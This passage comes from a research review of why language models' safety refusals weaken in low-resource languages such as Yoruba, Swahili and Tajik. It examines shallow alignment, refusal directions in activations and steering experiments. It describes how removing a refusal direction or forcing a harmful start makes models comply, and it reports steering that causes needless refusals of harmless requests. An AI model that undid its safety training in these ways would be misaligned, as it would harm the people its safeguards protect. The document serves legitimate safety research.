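The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, as expected if the change went deeper. General performance fell only slightly, with the model's answers beating those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time on a general test, down from 51.8%. The optimised strings still worked fairly often, so shallowness is not the only weakness they exploit. The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, and the test requests were in English.

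### What later work adds

Research since then mostly takes shallow alignment as given and tries to explain or repair it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives shallow alignment mathematically. A model tends to continue an answer the way it began it, and where this tendency is strong, supervised fine-tuning and DPO have little effect on the later tokens. The first update leaves those tokens almost unchanged, so later updates have little effect on them either.

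The depth of safety fine-tuning also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents training examples in stages. Averaged across three models, the staged version suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO over tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe answers. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before answering, reports that the trained models diverge strongly from the base model throughout their responses to harmful requests, but only slightly on ordinary requests.

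*ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the conversation and then a decision before it replies. The effect of training is then spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and fades in the reply. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on which decision was inserted. The model therefore still depends heavily on a few tokens, but they now come after the assessment.

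A model with shallow safety training can still keep track of harm after it has started answering. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart in a model's activations as the answer goes on. The signal is much clearer at an inserted copy of the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn than at the answer's own tokens. So the model has the information it would need to stop, but doesn't use it.

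It is hard to judge from test scores how far this applies to the strongest commercial models. *AIR-BENCH Live* attributes the perfect scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 entirely to filters that blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Those scores therefore don't measure how deep the models' own safety training is or how well it carries across languages.

### One request in two languages

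Shallow training does not by itself imply a gap between languages. Suppose a model is trained on English safety data to answer "How do I break into someone's house?" with "Sorry, I can't", and that the training changes only the probabilities of the first three or four tokens. A user then asks the same question in Swahili.

If the training tied refusal to a concept of harm that the languages share, the Swahili question activates that concept in the middle layers, much as *petit* and "small" activated the same features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This makes the model more likely to decline, and its last layers express the refusal in Swahili, beginning with *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't"). The model then completes the refusal using what it learned about apologies in pretraining. The training changes only the first few tokens of the response, but the change works in every language in which the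 model recognises the harm.

If the training instead linked the refusal to English phrases such as "break into", the Swahili question won't trigger it. The model then answers roughly as it would have before safety training, and may well give instructions.

The change could also be specific to English in its output. The Swahili question might activate the concept of harm, but the training made only the English word "Sorry" more likely. The model would then either refuse in English or, if it strongly tends to reply in Swahili, begin an ordinary Swahili answer.

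Depth and language are therefore separate properties, and each needs its own test:

| What safety training changed | English request, with a harmful start forced on the answer | Ordinary Swahili request |
|---|---|---|
| First tokens only, tied to a shared concept | Harmful answer | Refusal |
| First tokens only, tied to English wording | Harmful answer | Harmful answer |
| The whole answer, tied to a shared concept | Refusal | Refusal |
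| The whole answer, tied to English wording | Refusal | Harmful answer |

Learning something in pretraining doesn't guarantee that it will be available in every language either, as the experiment with invented facts about companies like Cultramive showed.

Safety training may well teach a model to respond to the wording of a request rather than its intent. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that refusals in training data tend to coincide with simple cues, such as the words "exploit" or "vulnerability", which are easier to learn than intent. Once such a cue predicts the standard refusal well enough, little error is left to correct, so training stops before the model has learned to recognise intent. The paper supports this with a heuristic analysis of a simplified model. It deals with harmless requests that contain alarming words, but the same shortcut would fail on a harmful request in Swahili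 that contains none of the English cues.

The evidence so far is indirect, because nobody seems to have published the direct test, which would repeat the token-by-token comparison of base and tuned models in several languages. A simpler test would force a model that complies with harmful requests in Swahili to begin its answers with *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't"). If its answers then became safe, only the opening would have been missing. If it still went on to give instructions after the apology, the problem would go beyond the opening.

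### Are refusals tied to English wording?

*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about demographic groups in English but none in Swahili. Over 60% of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. The paper concludes that the model was responding to English phrases rather than their meaning, though the researchers could not inspect the mechanism.

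Another possible explanation is that English and Swahili share a signal of harm that is slightly weaker in Swahili. These prompts were harmless, so the English refusals were presumably borderline decisions, and a slightly weaker signal could have fallen below the refusal threshold in every case. The result also doesn't show how GPT-5.2 treats a clearly harmful request in Swahili.

Other findings suggest that refusal is not strictly tied to English wording. When *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama on English refusals alone, harmful answers became rare in most of the other languages too. Refusals that depended on English phrases could not have carried over in this way. English preference tuning against toxic text also carried over to other languages. In the 8-billion-parameter model, however, the same English-only refusal training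 often made the model reply in the wrong language. This would be expected if requests in any language could trigger refusal but the training had mainly made English words more likely.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures how much usefulness models lose through safety training by comparing them with versions whose refusals the researchers had removed. The loss was consistently greater outside English. If safety training affected only responses to English wording, models should lose no usefulness in other languages, unless the developers had also trained refusals in those languages. The training evidently reaches other languages, partly by making the models less useful in them. The researchers acknowledge that removing refusals may slightly affect other abilities, which would distort the comparison.

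In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found that later fine-tuning in one language, even on harmless data, can also weaken safety in others. Their result, from models with up to 4 billion parameters, suggests that the languages share at least some of the mechanisms behind refusals.

Neither version of the shallow fine-tuning explanation accounts for models whose least safe language is English, such as Grok. A shallow change tied to English wording should make English the safest language, while one tied to a concept shared across languages should make all languages about equally safe. Explaining Grok would require a further cause that weakens refusals specifically in English.

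### Models that reason in English before they answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English whatever the language of the prompt. This offers a way to test the shallow fine-tuning explanation. If a model fails to refuse a Swahili request because the request lacks the English wording that triggers refusal, then reasoning about it in English should supply that wording and restore the refusal.

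Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Matters*, steered the reasoning of four open models by supplying its first few words, either in English or in the language of the prompt. They tested the models on 500 mathematics problems and on 2,000 prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. These are the averages across the four models:

| Prompt language | Maths correct, reasoning in English | Maths correct, reasoning in prompt language | Unsafe responses, reasoning in English | Unsafe responses, reasoning in prompt language |
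|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7% | 85.9% | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| Spanish | 88.0% | 72.5% | 12.3% | 13.3% |
| Russian | 86.7% | 81.6% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Japanese | 84.9% | 66.3% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Korean | 83.7% | 75.4% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Swahili | 57.4% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Telugu | 70.0% | 46.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Reasoning in English more than doubled the models' score on Swahili mathematics but left their safety in Swahili unchanged. It made the models noticeably safer only in Russian. This difference between capability and safety is hard to explain if the models needed only English wording to refuse. However, the unsafe-response rates in Swahili and Telugu were already low, possibly because the models understood the prompts poorly, so there was little room for improvement.

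Telling a model to think in English makes it only marginally safer, as *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) found with models that process images as well as text.

The closest test is in *ACTR* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 12B, two open models that often reason in English. For each MultiJail request in another language, the model was made to answer from the reasoning it had produced for the English version. Averaged over six languages, Qwen's unsafe-response rate went from 16.1% to 16.0% and Gemma's from 8.4% to 8.0%. With the same English reasoning, Qwen gave unsafe answers to about 12% of requests in English, about the same share in Thai and Chinese, and about 28% in Nepali.

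So for these two models, reasoning quality does not explain the gap. An English trigger could still be part of the explanation if safety training tied refusals to the wording of the user's request rather than to the model's reasoning. The result also fits the idea that the effect of safety training is tied to English output. The model may work out in English that a request is harmful, but it still has to begin its answer in Nepali, where the training may have done little to make a refusal likely.

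Zhang, Yu and colleagues counted cases in which a grader rated the model's reasoning safe but its answer unsafe. With Qwen, this happened on under 1% of MultiJail requests in English and 6.7% in Nepali, where it accounted for only about a quarter of the unsafe answers. On AdvBench-X, another set of harmful requests, it accounted for more than half of Qwen's unsafe answers in Bengali. The researchers also estimated how much the reasoning influenced attention while the model wrote its answer. This influence was generally, though not always, weaker in languages with higher unsafe-response rates.

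Reasoning clearly can affect refusal within a language. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined four open models and found that fixing a particular piece of reasoning made it much easier to predict whether the model would refuse. In the tests by Zhang, Patel and colleagues, the Grok configurations that reasoned first were also safer, though they remained less safe in English than in Bengali.

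The first few tokens may also not determine whether a reasoning model refuses. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and Indian languages that reasons mostly in English script even when the prompt is in Hindi or Tamil. They strengthened the model's internal signal of harm on prompts it had previously answered harmfully. When they did this in a single pass, the effect died out within about two layers and never reached the output. When they repeated it for every token the model generated, the model refused 65% of the time. In this model, refusal seems to develop over the course of the reasoning and the answer, which a change confined to the opening words could not explain. They have tested this in only one reasoning model.

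## Whether refusal has one direction in every language

To strengthen a model's internal signal of harm, researchers first have to find it, usually by computing a refusal direction. The geometric explanation depends heavily on whether that direction is the same in every language. If it isn't, harmful requests in Yoruba may move the model's activations in a way that English safety training never linked to refusal. Finding the direction requires access to a model's activations, so all the evidence comes from open models. Most have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and none is a frontier model.

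### Computing the direction and testing it

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in English. They recorded activations at the marker tokens that come between a user's request and the model's answer, because by then the model has read the whole request. At one layer and one token position, the refusal direction *r* is:

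r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

A harmful request and a harmless one differ in topic, length and wording as well as harmfulness. Averaging over 128 of each cancels much of that variation and leaves whatever consistently distinguishes the two sets, which could include more than harm. The harmless instructions came from Alpaca, a general-purpose collection, so any consistent difference in style between it and the harmful collections also ends up in *r*.

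Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example needs only two. Suppose the harmful instructions average (6, 2) and the harmless ones (2, 1). Then *r* is (4, 1), and its length |r| is about 4.1. The harm score of an activation *x* is:

harm score = (x · r) / |r|

The dot product x · r multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The harmful average scores 6.3 and the harmless average 2.2, and the difference of 4.1 is the length of *r*. Adding *r* to any activation raises its harm score by 4.1, which moves a typical harmless request to where a typical harmful one would be.

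This lets researchers test whether the direction causes refusal. A direction could separate harmful from harmless requests without affecting what the model does, and then adding it should change nothing. Arditi and colleagues added *r* at a single layer, at every token position, while the models processed 100 harmless instructions. The models began refusing them. Gemma 7B, asked for three physical benefits of yoga, declined because yoga could be dangerous. Researchers also run the reverse test by removing the direction and checking whether refusals of harmful requests disappear.

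Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate for *r*. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and five marker positions, so it has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that performed best in both tests on a separate set of instructions and had little effect on other behaviour. The refusal direction is therefore the most effective of many candidates, and the best layer for English need not be the best for Tajik.

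### Fourteen languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* applies the method to 14 languages. The researchers used Google Translate to put the English instructions into 13 other languages, creating a dataset called PolyRefuse, and tested models on 572 harmful requests in each language. They translated the responses back into English, and an open grading model called WildGuard classed each one as a refusal or as compliance. These are some of the compliance rates:

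| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Compliance here means any reply that isn't a refusal, including a confused one, although papers often treat such figures as unsafe-response rates. Llama 3.1 8B understood very few of the Yoruba requests in the test by Anyanwu and colleagues, so much of the 82.9% counted as compliance is probably useless text.

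Llama complied with 25% of the Japanese requests but only 10% of the Thai ones. This fits a shortage of safety data better than a shortage of pretraining text, because Meta listed Thai but not Japanese among its fine-tuning languages. Flaws in the Japanese translations are an unlikely cause, since Qwen and Gemma each had compliance rates in the two languages within about a percentage point of each other. But Llama also complied with few requests in Dutch (3.0%) and Russian (3.8%), neither of which was on Meta's list, so a language evidently doesn't always need refusal examples of its own.

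The researchers compared the refusal directions of different languages using cosine similarity and found them nearly parallel. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions almost always have a similarity within a few hundredths of 0, so even a moderate similarity is unlikely to be chance. In Llama, the similarity between languages peaked around layer 12, close to where the researchers had found the most effective direction.

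One step in the method makes this result narrower than it sounds. Before computing a language's direction, the researchers discarded harmful requests with a negative refusal score:

refusal score = log(P) − log(1 − P)

*P* is the probability that the model's answer begins with a token that typically opens its refusals in that language, such as "Ich" in German. The score is negative when *P* is below 50%. The German direction therefore comes from requests the model was already inclined to refuse. Parallel directions show that when a model is about to refuse in German, its activations shift much as they do in English. They show less about the harmful requests the model answers, which create the gap.

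The filter causes a further problem in Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues, who use an extended version of PolyRefuse, report 260 harmful training requests per language. If Llama refused these as rarely as it refused the test requests, it would refuse about 44 of them, but the method calls for 128. Either the Yoruba average uses far fewer requests, or the filter let through many that Llama answered. The second is quite possible, because the researchers identified the English word "I" as the token that opens Llama's Yoruba refusals, and "I" can begin almost any English reply.

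### What adding the English direction does

Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most languages. Directions computed from German or Thai worked about as well. In Yoruba, though, the English direction only reduced compliance from 58% to 28%. The researchers argue that refusal is hard to induce in a language where the model has no safety alignment. The intervention may also have been too weak, because they never scaled the vector beyond its original length.

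These figures cover only harmful requests. Adding the direction can make a model refuse to discuss yoga, so a fall in German compliance might come with refusals of harmless German requests. The experiment therefore shows that the English direction can switch on refusal in German, but not that the model gets better at deciding when to refuse.

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, did test harmless requests, though only 50 per language. Faruna added as much of the English direction as each activation needed to reach a fixed minimum harm score. At the highest minimum tested, Qwen2.5 7B's refusals of harmful requests in Hausa rose from 4% to 55%, but it also refused 50% of the harmless ones. Refusal was much more selective in Igala, a Nigerian language, where refusals of harmful requests rose from 2% to 51% and the model refused only 6% of harmless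 ones. Llama 3 8B refused nearly everything, harmless or not, in all four Nigerian languages tested.

Faruna also read 128 outputs and found that many apparent refusals from the 7–8 billion parameter models were statements that the model did not understand the language. In Llama 3.1 70B, most were real refusals. The study's numbers don't always agree. For example, it reports that refusals in Arabic rose by 21 percentage points from a starting rate of 90%, which would put them above 100%. Faruna's claim that the English direction makes Arabic less safe in every model therefore needs replication, especially as the results on PolyRefuse suggest the opposite.

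### Poor separation as the cause of the gap

If languages share a refusal direction, something else must explain why models refuse less often in some of them. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* proposes a version of the weak-signal account, in which harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters in English but overlap more in other languages. Harmful requests that a model answered fell between the two clusters.

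An experiment supports the idea that position matters. The researchers computed the average difference between harmful requests that a model had answered and ones it had refused, then shifted the answered requests back by that amount. Llama then refused all of them in German, Russian and Thai, and 79% in Korean. The researchers did not report this test for Yoruba, the language with by far the largest gap.

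To measure separation, they used the silhouette score. For each request, *a* is its average distance from other requests of its own kind, harmful or harmless, and *b* is its average distance from requests of the other kind:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Averaged over all requests, the score is near 0 when the clusters overlap completely and near 1 when they are tight and far apart. If the proposal is right, languages with lower scores should have higher compliance rates:

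| Language | Gemma separation | Gemma compliance | Llama separation | Llama compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.31 | 0.4% | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| German | 0.29 | 1.4% | 0.22 | 3.5% |
| Chinese | 0.28 | 3.1% | 0.23 | 11.9% |
| Thai | 0.28 | 4.5% | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| Yoruba | 0.23 | 56.6% | 0.32 | 82.9% |

Gemma fits the pattern, since its five languages rank in the same order on both measures before rounding. Llama doesn't fit. It separates harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with 82.9% of the harmful ones in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen doesn't fit either, because its separation in Yoruba is second only to English, yet it complied with 74% of harmful requests in Yoruba.

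The researchers noticed this and suggest that Yoruba's harmful requests form a compact cluster that lies close to the harmless ones. This is arithmetically possible. With *a* at 8 and *b* at 10, the score is 0.2. If the cluster tightens so that *a* falls to 6, the score rises to 0.33 even if *b* falls to 9. But if tightness can raise the score this much, the score is a poor measure of the separation that the proposal is about.

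The silhouette score also reflects differences unrelated to harm. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a model with very limited ability in Yoruba might still produce well-separated clusters from a few familiar words or a repeated sentence pattern, without recognising harm. Aziz and colleagues used a more relevant measure, separation along the refusal direction alone, and found that harm remains decodable even in most low-resource languages.

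### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse, so its odd results might be peculiar to Yoruba. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the procedure on one model, Qwen2.5 14B, and added three languages: Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia; and Tajik, a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic. Bashkir and Tajik have even fewer language resources than Yoruba, by a standard classification.

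| Language | Compliance before | Compliance after adding the English direction | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Adding the English direction almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian and roughly halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. Gemma's compliance in Yoruba also fell by about half. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the models differ, but it suggests that Yoruba is not a special case. In languages where a model rarely refuses, adding the English direction still reduces compliance substantially, though much less completely.

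Separation follows compliance more closely in this model than in Llama or the smaller Qwen model, with only Bashkir and Tajik out of order. This modestly supports the weak-signal account, but the evidence comes from only five languages and one model. Yoruba's score of 0.085 is far below the 0.29 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, so the measure varies a lot even within a model family.

Ivanova then tested whether directions computed from the new languages work elsewhere, using the reverse test, in which an effective direction makes compliance go up. High starting rates make the raw results misleading. Compliance in Tajik was 92% after removing the Tajik direction, which looks like a strong effect until one notices that it was 92% before. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling by measuring how much of the possible increase took place:

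Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

The Tajik direction scores 0 on Tajik. The English direction scores almost 1 on Belarusian, where removing it raised compliance from 24.7% to 99.8%. The Bashkir direction scores −1.30 on Bashkir because removing it lowered compliance from 87.9% to 72.2%, whereas removing a refusal direction should raise compliance.

The correction magnifies small differences when the starting rate is high. The Belarusian direction scores 0.13 on Bashkir, but that score comes from a rise of less than two percentage points, to 89.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the later figure, 86.9% to 92.1%, includes the starting rate, so this result is hard to distinguish from no effect.

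Ivanova concludes that transfer depends on how safe the source language already is. The Belarusian direction worked nearly as well as the English one on most languages, including English, where it raised compliance to 93%. The Bashkir direction did almost nothing in English. Ivanova slightly overstates the result in saying that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language, because the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25% to 72%, a Δ of 0.63. A direction computed from a very poorly protected language can evidently still affect refusal in another language.

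The weak results might come from the calculation itself. Ivanova followed the procedure that keeps a harmful request only if the model is inclined to refuse it, and Qwen complied with 92% of the Tajik test requests. An average over few real refusals, or over requests the filter let through by mistake, would be noisy whether or not Tajik shares a direction with English. Machine translation adds more noise. Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir.

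The choice of layer also affects the comparison. At layer 30, which gave the most effective English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. When Ivanova compared directions across all layers, similarity to English peaked at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and at about layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. A comparison at one layer can therefore miss a resemblance at other layers. But some layer will always have the highest similarity, and a peak away from layer 30 doesn't show that the model uses the signal there to refuse.

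### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* examines how much of the English refusal direction appears when a model reads harmful requests in four African languages. The researchers translated a set of questions that models should not answer. Native speakers corrected the translations, then rewrote each question to sound more like how people in their community would ask it. Some changes were small. For example, a Swahili phrase meaning "goods that have been stolen" became a shorter one meaning roughly "theft goods".

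For each language, the researchers computed a direction of its own, *r_lang*, from harmful and harmless prompts in that language. They describe no filter for requests that the model was inclined to refuse. They then calculated the retained component, the percentage of the English direction, *r_en*, that the other language's direction recovers:

retained component = 100 × (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en)

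This equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the ratio of the two lengths. A language can therefore score low because its direction points elsewhere, or because harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together than in English. At 100%, the language would reproduce the full English difference. At 0%, the two directions are at right angles, and a negative score means that harmful prompts lie slightly towards the harmless side, as English defines it. These are the results for the literal translations at layer 16:

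| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the twelve results are below 10%, and six are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, where the cosine similarity is 0.46 and the Swahili direction is about 59% as long as the English one. Multiplying the two gives 27%.

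Adapting the prompts to the local culture, rather than translating them literally, changed the retained component by less than four percentage points in every case. Llama's Swahili result rose slightly, to 27.7%. Switching languages had a far greater effect. Within each language, the literal and localised directions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. Some of that similarity arises because both calculations subtract the same harmless prompts.

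Those harmless prompts are the main reason to be cautious about the low scores. In PolyRefuse they are translations of the same English instructions, but here the source varies by language. The English prompts come from a dataset of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a collection of translated sentences, and the Hausa and Swahili ones from a multilingual collection of instructions. The Twi direction therefore includes any difference between ordinary Twi sentences and harmful questions, such as whether the text is a question. This could push it away from the English direction even if the model represented harm identically in both languages.

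The confound can't explain everything, though, because all three models received the same Swahili prompts and only Llama retained a substantial part of the English direction. Native speakers who read the outputs also thought Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili, so in this case the geometry matches the behaviour.

On another measure from the same work, a higher retained component did not consistently go with more refusals. This measure was the probability that a model would produce one of several standard refusal phrases. Averaged over models, it was 3.6% for literal prompts in Hausa and 0.2% in Swahili, although Hausa retained less of the English direction on average. The measure misses refusals that are worded differently or written in an unexpected language.

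Layer 16 may also be the wrong layer to examine. On PolyRefuse, the resemblance between languages in Llama peaked around layer 12, and Ivanova's results suggest that the best layer can vary by language. The tokenizers also break Amharic into many small fragments, which probably distorts its activations for reasons unrelated to safety.

### What "universal" can mean

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* claims universality only for safety-aligned languages, meaning those in which a model already refuses fairly reliably. The boundary is imprecise. The researchers counted Thai as safety-aligned although Qwen2.5 7B complied with 21% of the Thai requests, not far below the larger Qwen's 24.7% in Belarusian, which Ivanova calls partially aligned. The restriction still matters a great deal because it excludes the languages where the gap is largest.

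Within that restriction, there is good evidence that one direction can control refusal in many languages. This may also be true of masked diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a direction computed in English works in Chinese and vice versa, though both are high-resource languages.

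Even within one language, several different directions can control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, all in English. The categories included harmful requests, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs close to right angles. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The more strongly a direction was added, the more harmful and harmless requests the model refused, in about the same proportions for every direction. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more details.

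Adding a direction to a model's activations can therefore change its response even when the request itself doesn't move the activations that way. A question with missing information doesn't move the activations the way a request for help with a crime does, but adding either direction makes the model decline. Likewise, adding the English direction raises refusals in Tajik, but this doesn't show that harmful Tajik requests ever use that direction. The adding test shows what happens once the signal is present. To find out whether a request in Tajik or Twi produces it, researchers have to measure the activations without altering them, as the retained component does.

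Given this distinction, a model can have a universal refusal mechanism and still have a large safety gap. English safety training could build one mechanism that works in any language once activated, but harmful requests in Yoruba might activate it only weakly. That would fit the success of English-only refusal training in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and it would explain why a push along the English direction restores many refusals in Bashkir without training in that language. It doesn't explain why the same push still fails on about two in five harmful Bashkir requests. Those requests may need a stronger push, or the model's Bashkir may be too weak for any signal of harm to produce a sensible refusal.

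## Requests recognised as harmful but not refused

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and answered anyway. The model must have recognised the harm for a small adjustment to restore refusals without making it refuse many more harmless requests.

*SEAM* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, tests whether models recognise harmful tasks by showing them the pages involved and separately asking whether to go ahead. When the same models acted on those pages, they carried out 18–51% of the harmful tasks. They had answered "stop" to 81–89% of the harmful tasks they carried out. Models that did not reason first were much less accurate. They answered "stop" to 62–73% of harmful tasks but also to 38–44% of harmless versions of them, so their "stop" was weak evidence that they had recognised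 the harm.

Researchers could use the same test for requests in Swahili, but asking directly about harm may make a model check for harm when it would not have done so while simply answering. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording the model's activations while it handles the request normally.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the marker tokens between the request and the answer were missing. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request and at the last marker token in open Llama and Qwen chat models.

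At the last token of the request, a model's activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model responded wrongly. Harmful requests that it answered lay closer to harmful requests it refused, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to harmless ones it answered. At the last marker after the request, the activations instead grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer. The models apparently represented the harm by the end of the request, but whether they would refuse was determined a few tokens later.

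Zhao and colleagues computed a direction at each of the two token positions. Their "harmfulness direction" comes from the earlier token and is separate from the ordinary refusal direction, which some papers also call a "harmfulness direction". In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar figure, 0.16, for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

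Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the usual test doesn't distinguish them. The researchers instead followed a request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

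The result is harder to interpret because "No" is also a word of refusal. In the researchers' slides, adding the refusal direction to a request about making a bomb changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which denies that the request is harmful. A direction that represented harm would be unlikely to do that. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao suggested that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by directly prompting words of refusal.

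Although these tests do not compare languages, they make it plausible that a model could represent a Swahili request as harmful and still not refuse it. This certainly happens for reasons other than language. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harm signal in place. *SafeDepth* (2026), a paper on varying how much computation a model spends on each token, trained a classifier to detect harmful intent from activations. At layer 20, the classifier correctly flagged 62 of 200 harmful prompts that the model still answered harmfully.

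### Three models in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues looked for the same mismatch across languages. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests in each, and tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply was a refusal.

| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
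|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The averages hide some odd cases. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its few refusals were unrelated to whether the request was harmful. It was barely more selective in Yoruba, where it refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, although it looks much safer there if only harmful requests are counted.

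The smaller drop in refusals, from high- to medium-resource languages, depends partly on the grader. Llama refused 57% of harmful requests in Japanese and 51% in Korean according to GPT-4o mini's labels, but about 95% in both according to those of PolyGuard, the open safety filter. The drop in low-resource languages depends less on the grader. Using another filter, Qwen3Guard, changed the average refusal rate for harmful requests in those languages by less than 4 percentage points for every model. When people checked 600 of GPT-4o mini's labels in those languages, they agreed with 92.5%. Most of the errors were answers labelled as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower.

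To test whether the models represented the requests as harmful, Aziz and colleagues computed a single refusal direction from all ten high-resource languages. They read activations at the last token and chose the layer where removing the direction reduced refusals most. Removing it there cut refusals of harmful requests in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models.

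They then gave every request in every language a harm score along this direction and measured the separation with AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Most languages scored above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. Some languages with a high AUC had very low refusal rates. Errors by the refusal grader can't affect the AUC, because it uses the dataset's own labels for harmful and harmless.

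In all three models, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Adding the direction restored many refusals, but low-resource languages needed more of it to reach their highest refusal rate. Under the geometric explanation, this means the signal is shifted more than it is missing.

This result can be consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that, at the end of the prompt, harmful requests that a model answered lay closer to the harmless ones. Those requests may move towards the harmless group without reaching it, so that they score too low to produce a refusal but still higher than most harmless requests.

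A high AUC doesn't prove that the models understood the requests, though. On Global-MMLU questions in four of the low-resource languages, the three models scored between 23% and 35%, where guessing would score 25%. A model that understands little Amharic might still react to a few alarming words, so "recognised as harmful" can only mean that the activations contain a usable signal of harm.

### How a threshold can fail

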